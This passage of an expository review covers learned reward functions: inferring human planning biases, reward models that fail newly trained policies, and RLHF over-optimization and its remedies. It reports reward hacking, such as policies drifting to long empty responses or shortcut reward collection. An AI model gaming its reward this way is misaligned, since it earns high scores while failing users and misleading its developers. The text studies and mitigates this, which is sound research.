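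In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to learn the person's planning method from data as well. (This Shah is not the one who developed the locally optimized losses.) Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner with the wrong model of the student's bias might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

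Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that it is impossible to learn both the planner and the reward from behaviour without further assumptions. Any reward is consistent with the behaviour if the planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. The hungry person might prefer snacks and plan well, prefer meals but look only one step ahead, or hate snacks and always choose the worst option.

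Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough to identify the reward, because maximizing a reward and minimizing its negative produce the same behaviour in every task. They therefore also assume either that the developer knows the reward in some tasks, and can use those to learn the planner first, or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, the learner starts from a planner trained to imitate perfect behaviour and then adjusts it together with the reward.

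They tested both on simulated people in 14 × 14 mazes where seven squares had a reward or a penalty. The six kinds of planner were perfect, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and two with hyperbolic discounting, one of which foresees its own changes of mind. Each was tested with and without Boltzmann noise. The learner was given 8,000 policies and modelled the planner with a neural network. In the method with known rewards, 7,000 of the policies were paired with their rewards. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

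| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume Boltzmann | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, person near-optimal | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Perfect, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Short-sighted, with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
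| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

The last column shows results with the neural network replaced by a slightly smoothed version of the exact planning calculation, which assumes that the person plans well. With the same network, both methods that learned the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural planner's errors are much larger than this benefit, since the exact calculation scored 98.1% with perfect planners.

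That conclusion holds only for the six people without noise. For them, the exact planner averaged 95.8%, and the method with some known rewards averaged 86.6%. For the six noisy people, the exact planner averaged 48.1%, and the other method averaged 92.5%. An exact planner that also allowed for noise might do well with both groups, but the paper doesn't test one.

Short-sightedness did less damage here than in the snack example. With the exact planner, the reward inferred from short-sighted people earned 87.5%, probably because the learner saw what each person would do from every square, including those next to the largest reward.

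The researchers also tested how well each learned pair of planner and reward predicted people's moves after the walls changed. When they trained both together without the near-optimal starting point, the pair predicted 72.4% of perfect planners' moves, more than any other method. But optimal planning with its reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum. With the exact calculation, the pair predicted 25.7% of the moves, and optimal planning with its reward earned 98.1% of the maximum.

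The 2.6% was the same for all 12 kinds of simulated person. This suggests that training barely changed the reward and that the neural planner learned to reproduce the behaviour without using it, which is the solution the impossibility proof describes. A developer who chose the method that best predicted behaviour, even in new mazes, would have picked the one with the least useful reward of those in the table and this comparison.

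## Reward models that fail a newly trained policy

People can often say which of two attempts at a task was better even when they can't write down a reward. Developers can fit a reward model to such comparisons and use the model to train a policy. That policy may do well while a second policy, trained later on the same reward model, does badly.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, use a common version of this method, which starts with a random policy and repeats four steps:

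1. The current policy acts, and the developer stores short segments of its behaviour.
2. A person, or a program standing in for one, compares randomly chosen pairs of segments.
3. The developer fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.
4. The developer trains the policy further on the updated reward model.

The third step assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model,

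P(segment 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two segments. If the totals are equal, each segment has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the observed answers as probable as possible.

The reward model is trained for accuracy, since its loss measures how well it predicts preferences and does not include regret. According to Skalse and colleagues' results, unlimited noisy comparisons of all possible behaviour would determine nearly everything about the reward. In this loop, however, people compare only the current policy's behaviour, which depends on the reward model.

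### A second policy for the cheetah

To test a reward model by relearning, McKinney and colleagues froze it, trained a new policy on it from scratch and scored that policy on the true reward. They knew the true reward because they had used it to generate the comparisons. A developer who needs a policy only for the original environment can keep the original policy and discard the reward model. But the reward model must work for training a new policy if the developer later wants to use a stronger training algorithm or a different kind of network.

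The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The researchers trained the first policy for different numbers of steps, including 1 million and 8 million. For each number, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each model. With more steps, the first policy earned a higher true return, but the new policies earned a lower one. A developer who judged the reward models by the first policy's return would therefore have preferred those that were worst for training new policies.

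Both the 1-million-step and 8-million-step settings used 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds. With 8 million steps, the first policy trained for 160,000 steps between rounds instead of 20,000, so it probably ran well from an earlier round. Most segments in an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting had a high true reward, while an example dataset from the 1-million-step setting covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts with random movements. Adding low-reward segments to the 8-million-step data would test this explanation more directly.

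### High rewards in an unvisited room

A second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid, divided into an inside and an outside room by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favoured staying inside, and the first policies mostly did, so the comparisons contained little behaviour from outside. The researchers then calculated a nearly optimal policy for each frozen reward model.

With single reward models, some of the new policies did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The reward models had assigned very high rewards to some cells that the first policies rarely or never visited, and the new policies went to those cells.

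Averaging five reward models removed these failures. The researchers fitted each model to a different resampling of the comparisons and put the models' outputs on a common scale before averaging. Every new policy then did at least as well as the corresponding first policy. Averaging made little difference to the first policies, so measuring only their returns would have missed its benefit.

Suppose staying inside is worth 10 per step, and five models value an unvisited outside cell at 14, −3, 4, 1 and −6. A policy trained on the first model alone goes outside. A policy trained on the five models' average stays inside, because the average for that cell is 2. Averaging helps here because the models' errors differ, and it would not have helped if all five had output 14.

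In a simpler 10 × 10 grid, training the first policy for longer did not significantly worsen relearning, although it moved the reward model further from the true reward by a measure that ignores scaling and potential shaping. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in a grid this small, the first policy either becomes optimal for the reward model, and so matches the new one, or explores too little for reward learning to work at all.

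The tasks and true rewards in these experiments were simple. Earlier researchers had seen relearning failures in Atari games, but possibly for other reasons. Using ensembles or training the first policy for less time might not help in larger problems.

### Repaired rewards under longer training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with an approximate reward written by a person. A network learns a correction to it by comparing a policy trained on the current reward with a reference policy, which may, for example, imitate a few human demonstrations.

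When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the training loss favours lowering the reward of the worse attempt over raising that of the better one. Suppose the written reward assigns 5, 4 and 1 to actions A, B and C, but the correct order from best to worst is B, C, A. The current policy takes A, the reference policy takes C, and a person prefers C. Lowering A's reward below C's leaves B with the highest reward, which is correct, whereas raising C's reward above A's would make the policy choose C.

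The repair can also stop too early. If a fourth action, D, is better than B but the written reward ranks it last, the next comparison is between B and C. The reward already ranks that pair correctly, so the repair stops and the policy never tries D.

The researchers repeated McKinney and colleagues' test by training new policies from different random starting points. In simulations of traffic control, insulin treatment and pandemic lockdowns, the new policies were close to optimal under the true reward. When training continued for more steps than the repair had used, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

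Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used. This is workable, but it means the reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimization. The retest covered only repaired rewards, so it doesn't show whether the repair method or the tasks made relearning easier than in HalfCheetah.

The researchers also explain how a reward model learned without a written reward failed in a fourth task, watering tomatoes on a grid. The true reward is given only for the first visit to each plant. In the comparisons, attempts that visited more tomato cells were preferred, and after 1,800 comparisons the model rewarded every step in a tomato cell. A policy trained on it stayed at one plant. The model fitted its comparisons, but they did not distinguish reaching a new plant from staying at one already visited.

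### Scores that rise while quality falls

Developers of language models use a similar method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes pairs of responses, people choose the better one in each pair, and the developer fits a reward model to the choices. The developer then trains the language model, now the policy, to maximize

average reward-model score − β · KL,

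where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from their starting point. A smaller β allows more movement.

For a single prompt, the best policy for this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 89.9% of the original responses are ordinary, with a true quality and score of 0, and 10% are good, with a true quality and score of 1. The remaining 0.1% are long and empty, with a true quality of −1, but the reward model gives them a score of 2.

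| β | Share of empty responses | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 32% | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

As the new policy trains, the reward model's score keeps rising, while true quality rises and then falls sharply. Researchers call this over-optimization. Only about one in 500 pairs in the original data contains an empty response, so the reward model's error on empty responses would hardly affect its accuracy on that data.

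Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured curves of this shape in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the small model's score kept increasing, but the gold score peaked and then fell, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that they also found that larger reward models and more data reduced the problem.

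*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Pan and colleagues that the gap between learned or written scores and true reward also grows as the policy optimizing those scores becomes more capable. Their experiment used rewards written by hand to contain errors, so it supports the general mechanism more than it supports any estimate for learned reward models.

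### Old comparisons with new weights

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why collecting more comparisons of the original responses may not be enough. If the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, the best fit to the original responses differs from the best fit to the trained policy's responses, as with the straight line fitted to a cubic curve. Unlimited data from the original policy would only make the fit to the original responses more precise.

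Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. For responses a and b, the weight is

π_new(a) π_new(b) / (π_old(a) π_old(b)),

where π is the probability of a response under each policy. The developer periodically refits the reward model with these weights, without new responses or human labels. The KL penalty then measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

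The table shows how often the gold model ranked a policy's response above a reference response. The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each.

| Language model and task | Before RLHF | Standard RLHF | With two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
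| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries, but a better reward model may explain only part of them. In a separate single-run test, standard RLHF reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing the KL penalty but keeping the original reward model raised the result to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the full method's improvement. The researchers also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating, so a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely would count only about 11% more.

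### New comparisons from the latest policy

A developer can also collect human comparisons of the latest policy's responses, refit the reward model, and repeat. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process, in which a gold model made the comparisons instead of people. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and they ran most settings eight times.

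Over-optimization generally shrank with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model. Most methods improved less after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth whatever choices the researchers made.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. It also worked much better than sampling from every round while keeping the total constant. McKinney and colleagues' explanation of the HalfCheetah result would predict the advantage over using only the latest comparisons, because the pooled data also cover the early responses. The samples covered the early responses too, but contained fewer comparisons in total.

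Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Restarting is a mild form of relearning, since the new policy has to improve from the original model's responses under the latest reward model. It is an easier test than starting from random behaviour because the original model already writes sensible text.

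More recent methods update the reward model during policy training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that a fixed reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Its proposed method scores the policy's new responses, drops the ambiguous ones and refits the reward model on the rest as positive and negative examples. This saves human labour, but the labels come from the reward model itself. If it confidently gave the empty responses a high score, they would presumably become positive examples.

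In these experiments, fresh or reweighted data reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. The policies had between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and another reward model usually scored their outputs, so the size of the effect in the largest current systems remains uncertain.

### Updates in the wrong direction

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and makes the policy's training more cautious. In the algorithm it uses, the policy generates several responses to a prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is lower. An error in the score does the most harm when it puts a response on the wrong side of the average.

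The final layer of the reward model turns a list of features h into a score. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the weights of that layer would have to change before a response crossed the average:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the response's score minus the group average and h̄ is the average feature list. They then multiply the response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the amount of caution.

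Suppose two responses both score 0.5 above average. One has features at distance 1 from the group's average, and the other at distance 10, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the first keeps 80% of its influence. The second has a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely despite its above-average score.

On summarization and chat tasks, this method had the highest win rate in most settings, measured with a gold model. The comparison included ensembles, which require training and running several reward models. Ono and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles still fail when all their members reward the same irrelevant feature, as in the example where all five models output 14.

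### How far the comparison with regret-trained predictors goes

Predictors trained on regret and reward models can both support good decisions in the setting where developers train them and bad ones elsewhere, but mostly for different reasons. A predictor trained on regret can output (300, 400) for roads that take 30 and 40 minutes and still have zero loss on that trip. More trips of the same kind would not correct it, but anyone who compared the outputs with recorded times would notice the error immediately. A reward model can agree with the comparisons in its training data and still be wrong about behaviour that nobody has compared.

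Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, fitted a reward model to the true rewards along an expert's path to a goal, which appeared in one of two corners of a grid. The true reward was 1 for reaching the goal. The model learned to output about 1 whenever no goal was visible. This matched the true reward in training because the agent covered the goal when it arrived.

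When the researchers put goals in both corners, the model output about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. New policies trained on it still did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal remained the best option. The researchers argue that the model would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because a policy would go to that object. They did not test this, but the example shows that a reward model can be accurate on its training data, wrong on new data, and still useful until a particular new option appears.

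The comparison is closer in two respects. First, Bradley–Terry training fails to penalize some of the same errors as regret. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, just as adding 5 minutes to every street didn't change the choice between routes with the same number of streets. But if a new task can end early, adding −10 per step could make ending it immediately look best. In RLHF, people compare responses to the same prompt, so raising all the scores for one prompt by the same amount doesn't change the loss. This is harmless when the policy chooses among responses to that prompt, but misleading if a developer uses the scores to compare responses to different prompts.

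Second, developers often judge a reward model by the first policy's return, which amounts to selecting it by regret even though they fitted it for accuracy. Metoyer (2026) studied an explicit version of this selection in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. A search adjusted 12 numbers in a reward given to an agent for events such as picking up an object or opening a door. It favoured rewards that, when added to the task's own reward, helped agents succeed often during training on two tasks.

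The best reward from the main search method also beat training on the task reward alone on a task left out of the search. But agents solved that task in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 for a reward that a person had fitted to the task's events. Metoyer then added an action that let the agent immediately collect the stored reward for all the events. On one of the original tasks, average success during training fell from 83% to 14%, below the level without any added reward. An earlier hand-designed reward of the same form had failed in a similar way, so selecting rewards by their results may not have caused the weakness, though it did not prevent it.

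Some remedies carry over between the two fields, and the relearning test does so almost directly. A developer can freeze a travel-time predictor, change the roads or the solver, and measure regret on the true times, as Lee and colleagues did when they reversed the vertical streets. Pooling comparisons from several policies resembles training one forecast on several routing tasks. Both methods help to the extent that they add comparisons the earlier data lacked.

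Adding an error term to the loss helps a regret-trained predictor because regret doesn't determine the scale of its outputs. A reward model is already trained on prediction error, so data on the new policy's behaviour helps it more than an added error term would. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* cites a 2025 comparison in which accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how well RLHF turned out.

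Ensembles carry over only partly to decision-focused predictors. If several predictors each have zero regret on a trip because they rank the same route fastest, their average ranks it fastest too. But averaging predictions of (3, 4) and (300, 400) gives about (152, 202), which is no more useful as an estimate in minutes. Averaging might still reduce errors that vary randomly between predictors, such as those for a road that was never competitive in training.

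Keeping a new policy close to the old one is similar to moving the portfolios only a tenth of the way towards the solver's answer each month. Both methods limit the damage from wrong numbers by limiting how much the decision changes. Neither helps the driver whose usual road has closed, because the driver can no longer stay close to the old decision.
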